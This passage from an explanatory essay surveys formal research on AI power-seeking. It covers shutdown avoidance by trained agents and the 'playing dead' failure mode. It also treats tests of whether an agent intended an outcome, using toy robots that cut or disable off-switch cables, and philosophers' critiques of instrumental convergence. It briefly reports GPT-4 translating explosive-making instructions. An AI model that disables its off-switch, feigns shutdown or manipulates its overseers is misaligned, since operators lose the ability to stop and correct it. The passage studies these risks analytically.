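Turner had expressed some doubts earlier. In the 2021 AXRP interview, he said that maximising an objective seemed an unnatural way to get the properties people want from a transformative AI system. But he disagreed when a fellow researcher told him that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. The researcher had argued that the optimal policy for anything like the real world is impossibly complex and would take infinite computing power, so it is quite different from a skilled agent. Turner later wrote that the researcher was right, and that ignoring the point had made his own work much less useful.

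In *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), Turner extended the criticism to the vocabulary. He listed "power-seeking", "optimal", "reward" and "agents" among terms whose everyday meanings can mislead researchers, and estimated that he had probably wasted about 3,000 hours because of such words. Some readers objected that he was blaming the words for errors in reasoning. One agreed that the terms were suggestive but denied that the case for AI risk depended on them. This reply is fair for the theorems, at least, because their proofs would be equally valid if "POWER-seeking" had a meaningless name.

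Turner still thought the 2022 results were informative about decision-makers that choose according to outcomes they care about, such as the number of diamonds or paperclips a plan produces. On this reading, the parameter is the agent's internal goal, which the agent applies to its own picture of what it can do. How far the results apply to a trained system then depends on which internal goals training tends to produce.

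### Goals that fit the training

A count over all reward functions includes many that training has made implausible. For example, a robot that has played ten thousand good games of chess probably doesn't have the goal of avoiding chessboards. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore count only the goals that are still plausible after training.

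They assume that the agent learns a goal during training, meaning internal representations of outcomes it favours and disfavours. For simplicity, they treat the goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one used in training. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's actions were optimal in all the states it visited during training.

Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent that seeks the coin and one that seeks the end of the level earn the same reward. When other researchers put the coin elsewhere, their agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation even though its training rewarded the right behaviour.

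Krakovna and Kramar then consider a new state with a shutdown option. Suppose the owners of the chess robot move it to a building it has never seen. One action there shuts the robot down permanently, and the others lead to various rooms. The robot can't get back to any state from its training. Its behavior in training didn't depend on how much it values these rooms or being off, so any goal that fits the training still fits if the rewards for the new rooms and shutdown are rearranged.

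The proof depends on how often the robot can collect each reward. In this model, it collects the reward for shutdown once, when it arrives. It can collect the reward for a room repeatedly by staying there or returning. Let V be the expected number of times it visits the room, with later visits discounted. Let T be the reward for shutdown and R the reward for the room, both at least zero.

If shutdown is the best choice under some goal, its reward T must be at least V × R, the value of going to the room. If V is greater than 1, T is therefore greater than R. When the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth only R, while going to the room is worth V × T, which is more than T and therefore more than R, so the robot avoids shutdown under the new goal.

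Each room with V above 1 gives a different swap, so with n such rooms the choice is n-fold retargetable. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit, apart from ties, lead the robot to avoid shutdown. With nine rooms, that is at least nine tenths.

The number of rooms that count depends on the discount rate. At a rate of 0.9, a room the robot can reach in one step and stay in has a V of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. V falls with distance but remains above 1 for rooms up to 22 steps away. At a rate of 0.5, only rooms one step away count. As the rate approaches 1, every room the robot can keep returning to counts.

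The true share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown can be much larger than the theorem guarantees. Suppose there is only one room, one step away, and the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. At a discount rate of 0.9, shutdown is best only if its reward is more than ten times the room's, which happens for 1 goal in 20. The theorem guarantees only that shutdown is best for no more than half of goals. But in the 2021 theorems, an agent that is off keeps collecting the reward for being off. Under that convention, shutdown would be best for half of goals, ten times as many, although nothing about the robot has changed.

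### What the prediction assumes

Krakovna and Kramar list the simplifications in their argument and ask for work that relaxes them.

| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal | An agent with only a collection of habits may have no goal to apply in a new building |
| Training picks a goal at random from the compatible set | Training may favour goals that make shutdown attractive, or rule them out |
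| Rewards are never negative | If every step in a room has a penalty, shutdown can be attractive because it ends the penalties |
| The discount rate is high | An impatient agent may take the reward for shutdown instead of heading for a distant room |
| The agent can't reach any state from its training | The theorem can't count familiar rooms, because changing their rewards may contradict the training |
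| There are finitely many states and actions | The proof doesn't apply as it stands |

The argument also holds only if the robot could not reach the new rooms during training. If it could have entered the building but never did, that is evidence about how much it values what is inside. A goal that gives one of the rooms an enormous reward would then no longer fit its behaviour.

The most doubtful assumption is that the agent's goal is chosen at random. Neural networks learn some patterns much more easily than others, so the goals that fit the training are unlikely to be equally probable. Nobody has shown that the easily learned goals lead to shutdown as rarely as the others do. If an agent trained on obedient behaviour tends to acquire the goal of obeying, it matters little how many other goals fit the same training.

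Even so, the theorem comes closer to predicting what one trained agent will do than a count over all goals does. The agent's behavior in training is evidence about its goal, and the compatible set takes that evidence into account. If training drew a goal at random from the set, n/(n + 1) would be a lower bound on the probability that this agent avoids shutdown, apart from ties. In a count over all goals, the same fraction describes a population that may contain few goals like the agent's.

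This gain requires a stronger assumption about what is inside the agent. Pac-Man's six-number rule needs no goal, but Krakovna and Kramar's agent has one and carries it into the new building, where staying on helps the agent achieve it. An operator who accepts their argument needs some reason to think that the agent has a goal, though she doesn't need to know what it is.

### Small changes and playing dead

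Krakovna and Kramar's theorem doesn't apply if the trainers have already tested how the robot responds to shutdown, because the choice is no longer new. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study this case in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*. They start with an agent that accepts shutdown in one setting and ask whether it will still do so in a slightly different one.

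They model shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave. These might include being off or having handed control to people for good. Their main measure is the stopping time, the number of steps the agent takes to reach a safe state.

One of their results is about agents that are close to optimal for a known reward function. Suppose that in the original setting, such as a test environment, every policy whose total reward is within ε of the best possible stops in fewer than N steps on average. Then in a sufficiently similar setting, every policy within ε/2 of the best possible stops in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, as long as it doesn't "play dead". Gunter and colleagues measure similarity with a bisimulation metric, which compares how two environments behave, including their rewards and state transitions. The environments can have different numbers of states.

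Playing dead means entering a state that closely resembles a safe state but isn't one, because the agent can leave. A chess robot might go limp with its lights off while its computer is still running. Adding such a state can be an arbitrarily small change by the bisimulation metric, yet Gunter and colleagues prove that it can break their guarantee, because an agent that goes there may never shut down. The proof doesn't require the agent to deceive anyone. The agent can enter the lookalike state simply because doing so is as rewarding as shutting down.

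Gunter and colleagues' other result covers policies that need not maximise anything, including large language models. The state is a numerical representation of the text so far, together with some extra information, and each action adds a token, a small piece of text. The policy is the model itself, so applying the result doesn't require working out the model's goal. They define safety as the probability that the model eventually shuts down, and prove a limit on how fast this probability can fall as the inputs move away from those used in testing. The limit depends on how quickly the policy converges in the original setting.

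The guarantees have several gaps. Gunter and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever build nearly optimal agents for real-world goals, though they think it may be possible in restricted settings such as chess. An agent also counts as safe if it resists shutdown for a while, or manipulates the people deciding whether to shut it down, as long as it eventually shuts down. There is also no guarantee if the policy can tell for certain whether it is being tested or deployed.

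The agent must also be safe to begin with, though its safety can be an accident of its rewards. Gunter and colleagues mention an agent, studied by Martin and colleagues in 2016, whose rewards are all negative except for a reward of zero once it is dead. It heads for shutdown as soon as it can, so it is fairly safe but not very useful. By Gunter and colleagues' measure, an agent that stops to avoid negative rewards is as safe as one that stops because its operator asked it to. But if an operator later gave the first agent positive rewards to make it useful, that could remove its only reason to stop.

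These results cover small departures from the test setting, while Krakovna and Kramar's theorem assumes that the agent has completely left its training states. Many real deployments probably fall between these two cases, where neither the results nor the theorem gives a firm prediction.

Tarsney argues that results that depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to a thesis meant to hold for a wide range of both. But where his own definition of power does not rank an agent's options, a general tendency to seek power can't be used to predict which one the agent will choose. He expects such results to be more predictive when an agent has an opportunity to gain absolute or nearly absolute power, which a robot choosing between two rooms does not have.

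## Testing whether an outcome was sought (2018–2024)

POWER leaves out an agent's reasons by design. While Turner and others were extending the theorems, researchers who study causality and responsibility were building formal tests of whether an agent acted in order to bring about an outcome. Under most of these tests, an agent sought an outcome if it would have had no reason to act as it did had the outcome been going to happen anyway.

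### Two robots and a switch

Two robots work in separate buildings. Each building has an off-switch that an operator will press at step 5, and the cable to the switch runs across the floor.

Robot A earns 10 points for finishing a job that takes eight steps. If A leaves the cable alone, A switches off at step 5 and earns 0. If A cuts the cable, it loses 1 point but finishes the job, so it earns 9. Robot B has two routes. The short one takes two steps, earns 10 and breaks the cable under B's wheels. The detour takes three steps and leaves the cable intact, but earns 9 because B loses a point for arriving later. Neither robot's reward depends on what happens after its job is done.

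A therefore cuts the cable, B takes the short route, and both switches stop working. Suppose a robot with a dead switch can settle in any of three rooms or turn itself off, while a robot with a working switch stays off for good once the operator presses it. For a far-sighted robot and uniform random rewards, POWER is 4/5 after breaking the cable and 1/2 after sparing it. Both actions are equally POWER-seeking, so an operator who finds the broken cable and calculates POWER cannot tell from this whether her robot is like A or like B.

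### If the cable were going to break anyway

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from a causal model, a set of variables and equations that show how some variables determine others. It describes an agent's state of mind by the probabilities the agent assigns to different models and circumstances, and a utility for every way the world could turn out.

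They separate intending an action from intending an outcome. An agent intended an action if it performed the action, had at least one alternative, and expected no alternative to turn out better. A person with epilepsy doesn't intend a seizure, because they have no alternative to it. Both robots intended their actions in this sense, but that doesn't settle whether either sought the cable.

They define an agent as intending to affect outcome variables O by doing a if some set of variables O′, containing O, meets two conditions.

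- Some alternative action a′ would have been at least as good as a, if the variables in O′ had come out as they do under a.
- No smaller part of O′ is enough to make this true.

In symbols, the main condition is

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O′ as a would leave it),

where EU is the utility the agent expects.

For robot A, cutting the cable is worth 9 and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the cable were going to break anyway, leaving it alone would be worth 10, so A would have no reason to cut it. Both conditions hold, so A intended to affect the cable. By the same calculation, A intended to affect whether it was on at step 5 and whether it finished the job.

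For robot B, the short route is worth 10. If the cable were going to break anyway, the detour would still be worth only 9, so B would still take the short route. B's reason was its arrival time, since the detour would also be worth 10 if it got B there just as early. The cable and the arrival time together also pass the main condition, but the arrival time passes without the cable, so the test excludes the cable.

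The definition uses sets of outcomes because agents often have several reasons for acting. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man plants a bomb at a table where two people will have lunch, and each death is worth 50 to him. If one of them were certain to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so checking one death at a time would suggest that he intended neither. He would have no reason to plant it only if both were certain to die, so under the definition he intended to affect both.

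An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up taking. A doctor who operates on a dying cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the doctor didn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore also require an intended outcome to be the best one the agent thought possible.

Anyone applying these definitions needs to know the agent's beliefs and utilities and has to choose which alternatives to compare with the action. The choice of alternatives can change the verdict. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who is offered two jobs with the same salary and takes the one that would impress his girlfriend over the one that would please his parents. If the alternative is not working, he intended both to earn money and to impress her. If it is the other job, he intended only to impress her, because he would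 have earned the money either way.

Something similar could happen with robot A. Suppose it could also lock the operator out of the room, at a cost of 2. If that is the only alternative considered, A didn't intend to affect the cable, because cutting it is worth 9, and locking her out would be worth only 8 even if the cable were going to break anyway. A stays on either way, so only the cost differs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that doing nothing is often the natural comparison, and compared with doing nothing, A did intend to affect the cable.

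The verdict also depends on which events have separate variables in the model. In the "loop" version of the trolley problem, someone can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley onto a side track, where hitting a man will stop it. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who pulls the lever intended to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the person also intended his death.

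Robot A's case has the same structure. If the model has a single variable for whether the switch works, A intended to end the operator's control. If the model separates the press at step 5 from later presses, A intended to block only the press at step 5, and the operator's loss of control afterwards is a side effect. The second model is more useful to the operator because it implies that if she repairs the cable once the job is finished, A has no reason to cut it again.

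### Incentives in a diagram

Before building a system, designers often want to know what it will have reason to control. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, approached this question with causal influence diagrams. These diagrams have a node for the agent's decision, nodes for features of the world, and a node for utility, with arrows from causes to effects.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a feature X if, under every optimal policy, its expected utility would change if X alone behaved as though the agent had made some other decision d. Written out, the condition is

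E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U],

given whatever the agent observes when it decides. Everything other than X still responds to the decision the agent actually makes.

Robot A cuts the cable and earns 9. If the cable alone behaved as though A hadn't cut it, A would still take the penalty for cutting, switch off at step 5 and end up with −1. Because its utility would change, A has an instrumental control incentive on the cable. If only B's cable stayed intact, B would still arrive at step 2 and earn 10, so B has no such incentive.

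The most useful result in *Agent Incentives* is that a diagram permits an incentive of this kind on X exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision to X and on to the utility. Without such a chain, no choice of numbers can create the incentive, so a designer can sometimes rule it out from the diagram alone. A chain means that some choice of numbers would create the incentive, but the actual numbers may not. If the timings are left out, both robots' situations have the same diagram, with a chain running through the cable, so the diagram alone cannot rule out the incentive for B.

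Everitt and colleagues describe an algorithm that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the algorithm may have an incentive to manipulate opinions. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Its reward then no longer depends on changes in the user's opinions. The posts may still change those opinions, but only as a side effect.

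The definition leaves out features that the agent can't influence. Robot A would benefit from choosing when the operator presses the switch, but nothing it does affects the timing, so it has no control incentive there. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains this restriction by saying that incentives should help predict what an agent does.

An instrumental control incentive doesn't show that the agent sought the outcome. Suppose B's owner deducts half a point for a broken cable. B still takes the short route, because 9.5 is more than the 9 it would get otherwise. If the cable had stayed whole and nothing else had changed, B would have scored 10, so B now has a control incentive on the cable. But B breaks the cable only because doing so lets it arrive early, and it would rather leave the cable whole. The incentive shows that the cable's state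 affects B's score, but not which state B prefers or whether the effect is large enough to change its route.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier definition of intention by Kleiman-Weiner and others is more refined in this respect, because it picks out only the features that determine an optimal agent's behaviour. They also note that their results don't measure how strong an incentive is, and that the causal structure has to be known in advance. But a designer can use the method on a system before it has done anything.

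### An agent's reasons for its policy

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) combined the two approaches. Under its definition, stated informally, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He wouldn't start the fire if the money were coming anyway, but he still would if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

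Another of their examples is a robot sent to fetch coffee. It gets the beans, works the espresso machine and resists being switched off. The robot intends each of these steps, because it could leave any of them out of its plan if that step were going to happen anyway. Instrumental goals, which Omohundro and Bostrom had described informally, are therefore intended in a precise sense.

Their formal definition applies to a whole policy and keeps the earlier idea of a smallest sufficient set of variables. It also lets an agent intend an outcome in some circumstances but not in others. Suppose the operator presses the switch at step 5 only if a coin lands heads. A still cuts the cable, because cutting is worth 9 and leaving it alone is now worth 5 on average. If A were guaranteed to stay on whenever the coin lands heads, leaving the cable alone would be worth 10, and A would have no reason to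 cut it. So A intentionally keeps itself on when the coin lands heads, but not when it lands tails, because it would then have stayed on anyway.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause only outcomes that it believes its decision affects. They find that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition lacks this property. For example, a recommendation algorithm might earn a reward when the user keeps watching. The user sometimes falls asleep with the app on, which is the best possible result for the algorithm but one it can't influence. Because the earlier definition counts only the best possible outcome as intended, it implies that the algorithm intends the user to fall asleep and doesn't intend the ordinary viewing it chose its recommendations to produce.

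Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a chain of arrows from the decision to the utility, which is the same diagram condition as for an instrumental control incentive. Once the numbers are filled in, an agent can still have a control incentive on an outcome without intending it. When B loses half a point for a broken cable, it has a control incentive on the cable but doesn't intend to break it, since the detour would be worth only 8.5 if the cable were going to break anyway.

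All of this concerns what Bentham called direct intention. In law, an almost certain side effect can also count as intended. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance has murdered the passengers, even if their deaths were no use to him. By that standard, B is responsible for a cable it knew it would break. Ward and colleagues leave out such cases because they want to identify the agent's reasons.

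### Testing without knowing the goal

Each definition of intention so far requires knowing the agent's beliefs and utilities, which an operator can rarely determine for a machine. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version that does not require knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. Observers watch the agent in its ordinary environment, then change the environment so that the outcome is guaranteed. If the agent changes its policy in response, it intended the outcome, subject to the same condition about smallest sets.

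The operator could apply this test by disconnecting the switches before the robots start and telling them she has done so. A would leave the cable alone, and B would drive over it as before. She could conclude that A had sought to disable its switch and B hadn't, without knowing the value of either robot's job.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree if the agent acts optimally after every possible change to its environment and chooses a policy over an alternative only if the policy is strictly better. The table compares what an observer needs for each test.

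| Test | What the observer needs | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER-seeking | A model of the world and a distribution of goals | Yes | Yes |
| Intention (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) | The agent's beliefs and utilities, and a list of alternatives | Yes | No |
| Instrumental control incentive | The causal structure, and the utilities if the diagram permits an incentive | Yes | No |
| Subjective intention (Ward and colleagues) | The agent's beliefs and utilities, and a list of alternative policies | Yes | No |
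| Behavioural intention (Ward and colleagues) | The agent's conduct with and without the outcome guaranteed | Yes | No |

They applied the behavioural test to the CoinRun agents, using other researchers' experiments. One agent had learned to run to the end of the level. When the researchers placed a coin right in front of it, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its policy. An agent trained with coins in many places did not head for the end when a coin was right in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

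The test requires checking every possible smallest set of outcomes, which is rarely feasible outside toy worlds. The definition also attributes intentions to anything that adapts when its environment changes, which includes a great many systems. Ward and colleagues consider the definition more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

Guaranteeing an outcome can also change other things that affect a model's behaviour. Ward and colleagues asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that mentioning C-4 may have made the model recognise what it was translating, or may have changed how it weighed being helpful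 against being harmless.

The operator could run into the opposite problem. If A doesn't believe her announcement that the switch is disconnected, it will cut the cable just in case. Its behaviour won't change, so the test will wrongly clear it.

### Staying on and having options

The hub example from the 2021 theory shows why it matters which variable the test covers. In it, an agent either shuts down or goes through a hub to one of nine rooms. Suppose the reward is 0.3 for shutting down and 0.9 for the agent's favourite room. If the agent were guaranteed to stay on, it could press its own off button and still reach the room. By Ward and colleagues' definition, it therefore intends to stay on as a means to reaching the room.

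The agent doesn't intend to have nine rooms to choose from, because shutting down would still be worth 0.3 if all nine stayed open afterward. The number of open rooms has no causal path to the agent's utility.

An agent that has yet to learn its goal, by contrast, can intend to keep its options open. For example, a person might choose trade school because it keeps three careers open and they won't learn which one suits them until after their first school. If college also kept all three open, they would have no reason to prefer trade school, so they intend to have the extra option. For such an agent, POWER measures something it seeks.

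### Changing the robots' world

The difference between A and B becomes visible when the operator changes something. The table gives each robot's best choice, the value of that choice, and the value of the alternative.

| World | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| As before | Cuts the cable (9 against 0) | Short route (10 against 9) |
| Switch already dead | Leaves the cable alone (10 against 9) | Short route (10 against 9) |
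| Penalty of 2 for a broken cable | Cuts the cable (7 against 0) | Detour (9 against 8) |
| Second switch, costing 1 to disable | Disables both (8 against 0) | Short route, ignores the second switch (10 against 9) |

Any penalty between 1 and 9 stops B from cutting the cable but doesn't stop A. An operator who tested only robots like B would think a penalty of 2 was enough.

The penalty also changes B's reasons. B now takes the detour because it spares the cable, and would take the short route if that spared the cable too. So B intends to keep the cable whole, but only because of the penalty. If B knew the owner would not enforce the penalty, it would go back to the short route.

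If there is a second switch, the operator presses both at step 5, and either one is enough to turn a robot off. A gives up another point to disable the second switch because it needs both to fail. B will have finished by step 5, so it would lose a point for no benefit. B broke the first cable as a consequence of its route, and the second switch isn't on that route.

### The case for ignoring intent

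If a fire breaks out at step 6, neither operator can turn off her robot, whether the robot meant to disable the switch or was taking a short cut. The POWER calculation and the penalty on changes in attainable value both treat the two robots the same. In an emergency that seems right, because the operator needs a switch that works.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's own measure of blame shares this feature. An agent's blameworthiness for an outcome is how much more likely its action made the outcome than an alternative would have, reduced if the alternative was costlier. Suppose the cost of an action is only its effort, and the parameter that sets how much cost counts is 10. A gets 1 for the dead switch, because leaving the cable alone would have been easier than cutting it. B gets 0.9, because the detour takes slightly more effort than the short route. The calculation doesn't include intention,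 which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat as a separate component of moral responsibility.

A stronger argument applies to optimal agents. An observer who knows such an agent's goal and has a model of its world can work out everything it will do, except how it breaks ties. Every entry in the table of changed worlds can be derived from the robots' payoffs without deciding what either robot intended. An observer with the payoffs could also work out the intentions, since the subjective definition uses only utilities, beliefs and alternatives. A verdict about intent would therefore summarize information she already has.

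This argument is sound, and it removes one reason for asking about intent. Predicting what a machine will do doesn't require finding an inner urge beyond its goal. Ward and colleagues' equivalence theorem supports the same conclusion, because it implies that an optimal agent's intention amounts to how its behaviour changes when its environment does.

### The case for asking

In practice, the operator doesn't know the payoffs. She knows only that a cable is broken, which she would see with either robot. Suppose she thinks A and B are equally likely. If she adds a second switch, she should expect the robot to disable it with probability one half. If she first runs the test with a disconnected switch, she will know which robot she has. She can then be almost certain whether it would disable the second switch, and she will know whether a penalty of 2 is worth trying.

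The theorems can't show whether an agent sought an outcome. In their Pac-Man example, as in their other results, Turner and colleagues keep the rules fixed and vary the reward function, so the result is a count of goals in one world. Tests of intention keep the agent fixed and vary its world, so the result is a description of how that agent responds. This contrast is an inference from the two sets of definitions and is not stated in Turner's papers on the theorems or in Ward and colleagues' paper.

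Power-seeking theorems and tests of intention can be compared using a table with a row for every goal an agent might have and a column for every world it might face. Each entry is what an agent with that goal would do in that world. A power-seeking theorem counts the entries in one column where the agent seeks power, while a test of intention compares entries in one row to see how an agent with the same goal would act in different worlds.

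Knowing how many robots would disable a switch in each of two buildings doesn't determine how many would do so in both. Suppose that 60 of 100 robots would disable a switch in one building, and 60 of the same 100 would disable a switch in another. Anywhere from 20 to 60 robots might disable both. If the operator sees a robot disable the first switch, the probability that it would disable the second could therefore be anywhere from one third to 1.

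An observer with a distribution over goals can get the probability the operator wants by counting goals across both worlds at once. But this requires working out how each goal responds to the change, which is the information a test of intention supplies for one agent. The theorems about most reward functions don't include that step.

If she is designing a building for robots whose goals she doesn't know, a count of the goals that would lead a robot to break the cable is a good reason to put it out of reach, and she doesn't need to know which robots would seek to break it. If a robot has just broken a cable and she must choose between repairing it, adding a penalty and scrapping the robot, she needs to know whether that robot sought to break the cable.

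Even then, a finding that a robot didn't seek an outcome holds only for the world in which she tested it. Suppose a landslide makes both of B's routes eight steps long. B now has as much to lose from the press at step 5 as A does. It will give up a point to disable a second switch, since that leaves it with 9 and being switched off leaves it with 0. Its goal hasn't changed, and the earlier test was correct. B had left the second switch alone only because it could finish before anyone pressed it.

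## Philosophers test the theorems as predictions (2023–2026)

An operator can work out what an unfamiliar robot will probably do by counting goals only if those goals are a fair sample of the ones the robot might have. Between 2023 and 2026, several philosophers examined that assumption and the steps that follow it. Without disputing the proofs, they asked whether the proofs, or any argument from instrumental convergence, justify predicting that a capable AI system will pursue power on a scale that endangers people.

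### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Gallow separates two claims in Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence. The first is that having money, technology or power would help most agents. The second is that it would be rational for most agents to pursue them. Only the second predicts behaviour. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. An AI system whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its mind or hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk.

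Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could acquire wealth and technology with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes there would be few is assuming something about its desires, which the argument was meant to avoid. This goes a little too far, because a more capable agent would need less time and fail less often whatever it wanted, though acquiring wealth and technology still wouldn't be worthwhile for every goal.

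David Thorstad, another philosopher, asks how far agents would go to get power in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A prediction of catastrophe therefore needs what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue something like power so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. The claim is about how large a penalty an agent would accept, as well as what the agent wants. In the example of the two robots and the switch, a penalty of 2 was enough to make robot B spare the cable, while robot A needed a penalty above 9. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit implies that many agents would value human control so little that almost nothing would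 stop them.

Whether an agent has a reason to do something also depends on what it would do instead. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin starts from the common view that an action promotes a goal if it raises the chance of achieving it. This view needs a baseline, which can't be the chance if the agent does nothing, because doing nothing can itself promote a goal. For example, a job applicant may be certain to get the post unless he contacts the committee. Sharadin therefore compares actions in pairs, so that doing one thing rather than another promotes a goal.

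Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but agents will rarely have only those two options. The worrying case would be acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources, and Sharadin denies that this promotes almost any goal. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin reaches the same conclusion using a rival account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world fit that goal better.

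The gum example works because the goal is small, quick and either achieved or not. An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible can always use another computer. Sharadin answers that nobody has given a reason to expect most goals to be like the pi goal. He may be right, but then the disagreement is about what AI systems will want, which Bostrom meant his argument to leave open.

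### Desires drawn at random

Gallow sets aside two doubts about Bostrom's argument: that a superintelligent agent might have no desires, and that training an agent for a task might make it likely to want to do that task. He grants that the agent has desires and that, without careful design, they are a random draw from all possible desires. He then asks what rationality would make the agent likely to do.

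His model lists the ways the world might turn out, which he calls worlds, and gives each world W a number D(W) for how well it satisfies the agent. An observer who knows nothing about the agent treats these numbers as random. Gallow assumes that they all have the same average, μ, that each is as likely to be a given amount above μ as below it, and that knowing some of them tells the observer nothing about the others. The agent chooses the act A with the highest expected utility,

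Σ P_A(W) × D(W),

where P_A(W) is the probability of W if the agent does A.

Gallow proves that an agent making a single decision between two acts with different expected consequences is equally likely to prefer either one. This is because every set of desires has an equally likely mirror image, in which each world that was above μ is the same distance below it, and the reverse. If one set favours cutting the wire to an off-switch, the other favours leaving it alone.

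The odds can be uneven when there are three or more acts. Gallow assumes here that the numbers D(W) follow the same bell curve and that each world records which act the agent chose. The chance that an act is best then rises with

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²).

This is 1 if the act has one certain outcome, and it falls as probability spreads over more outcomes. Suppose a robot can stay in its bay, make a delivery or install new software.

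| Act | Equally likely outcomes | ‖P_A‖ | Chance that the act is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the bay | 1 | 1 | 38% |
| Make a delivery | 2 | 0.71 | 33% |
| Install new software | 4 | 0.5 | 29% |

These percentages match those in Gallow's own illustration of three acts. An average of four unrelated likes and dislikes is usually middling, so it is less often the best or the worst option.

Gallow calls this a bias towards leaving less to chance. If anything, it counts against an agent improving its own mind, which is on Bostrom's list, because the agent can't foresee what the improved version will choose. The bias is also limited, since in a single decision among n acts, each act has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being best, which is at least 25 per cent for three acts. He adds that a more likely act may still be very unlikely. For example, people asked for a number up to a billion are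 more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

A single decision is a poor test of instrumental convergence, though, because survival and resources are useful for what an agent does later. A robot that wants to lose at chess needs to stay switched on just as much as one that wants to win, since both have moves to make. The model in which any two acts tie leaves this out because it has no later moves.

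### Choices that lead to more choices

Gallow therefore turns to decisions with several stages. In one game, an agent sees a different prize each day and can take it or wait. Taking a prize ends the game. Suppose there are ten prizes, the agent must take the last one if it gets that far, and its desires for them are independent draws from the same bell curve. It takes the first prize only if it likes that one best, which happens one time in ten, so it waits the other nine. The arithmetic is the same as in the hub example with nine rooms.

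The result holds under two theories of how rational agents plan. A "resolute" agent chooses the best overall plan at the start and keeps to it, and nine of the ten plans begin with waiting. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will choose later and takes that as given, so it compares the first prize with the best of the others.

The two theories can disagree about whether information is worth having. In another of Gallow's examples, a perfect predictor has already given the agent 100 paperclips if it foresaw that the agent would later hand over one. If the agent learns the prediction first, it will see no reason to hand over the clip, so it should expect to end up with nothing. A sophisticated agent therefore gives up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant and expects to finish with 9. A resolute agent doesn't need to do this, because it can rely on itself to hand over the clip.

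The third bias is towards preserving desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new ones that will make it choose a. Even if the agent cares about whether its desires change, keeping them leaves it two possible futures and changing them leaves one. If the value it places on each future is drawn independently from the same distribution, the best future is one where it keeps its desires two times in three. This resembles the advantage of the twin rooms over the dead end. The bias has exceptions, such as an agent that can do what it most wants only by pressing a button that changes its desires.

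None of the three biases is a bias towards survival or power as such. Gallow shows this with a repeated game of Russian roulette. At each stage the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. If the game has at most nine rounds, there are ten plans, from never pulling the trigger to pulling it nine times, and all but one begin by pulling it. An agent that is equally likely to have any of these plans has a 90 per cent chance of pulling the trigger at least once and about a 50 per cent chance of being alive at the end. Its bias towards acts that may lead to more choices leads it to risk death.

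Gallow finds it equally unclear whether these biases would lead an agent to eliminate people. Humans might reduce its choices by threatening it, but they also force it to make decisions, so a future without them might contain fewer choices. Desire preservation comes closest to supporting the usual worry, since an agent that wants to keep its desires may resist people who want to switch it off and change those desires. He still concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false.

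That verdict seems harsh, since his own model gives some support to the 2021 theorem, in which one permanent outcome competes with many others. The roulette game shows that staying alive and having more choices ahead need not go together. An agent may also wait for one prize without wanting the others, as with the rooms beyond the hub.

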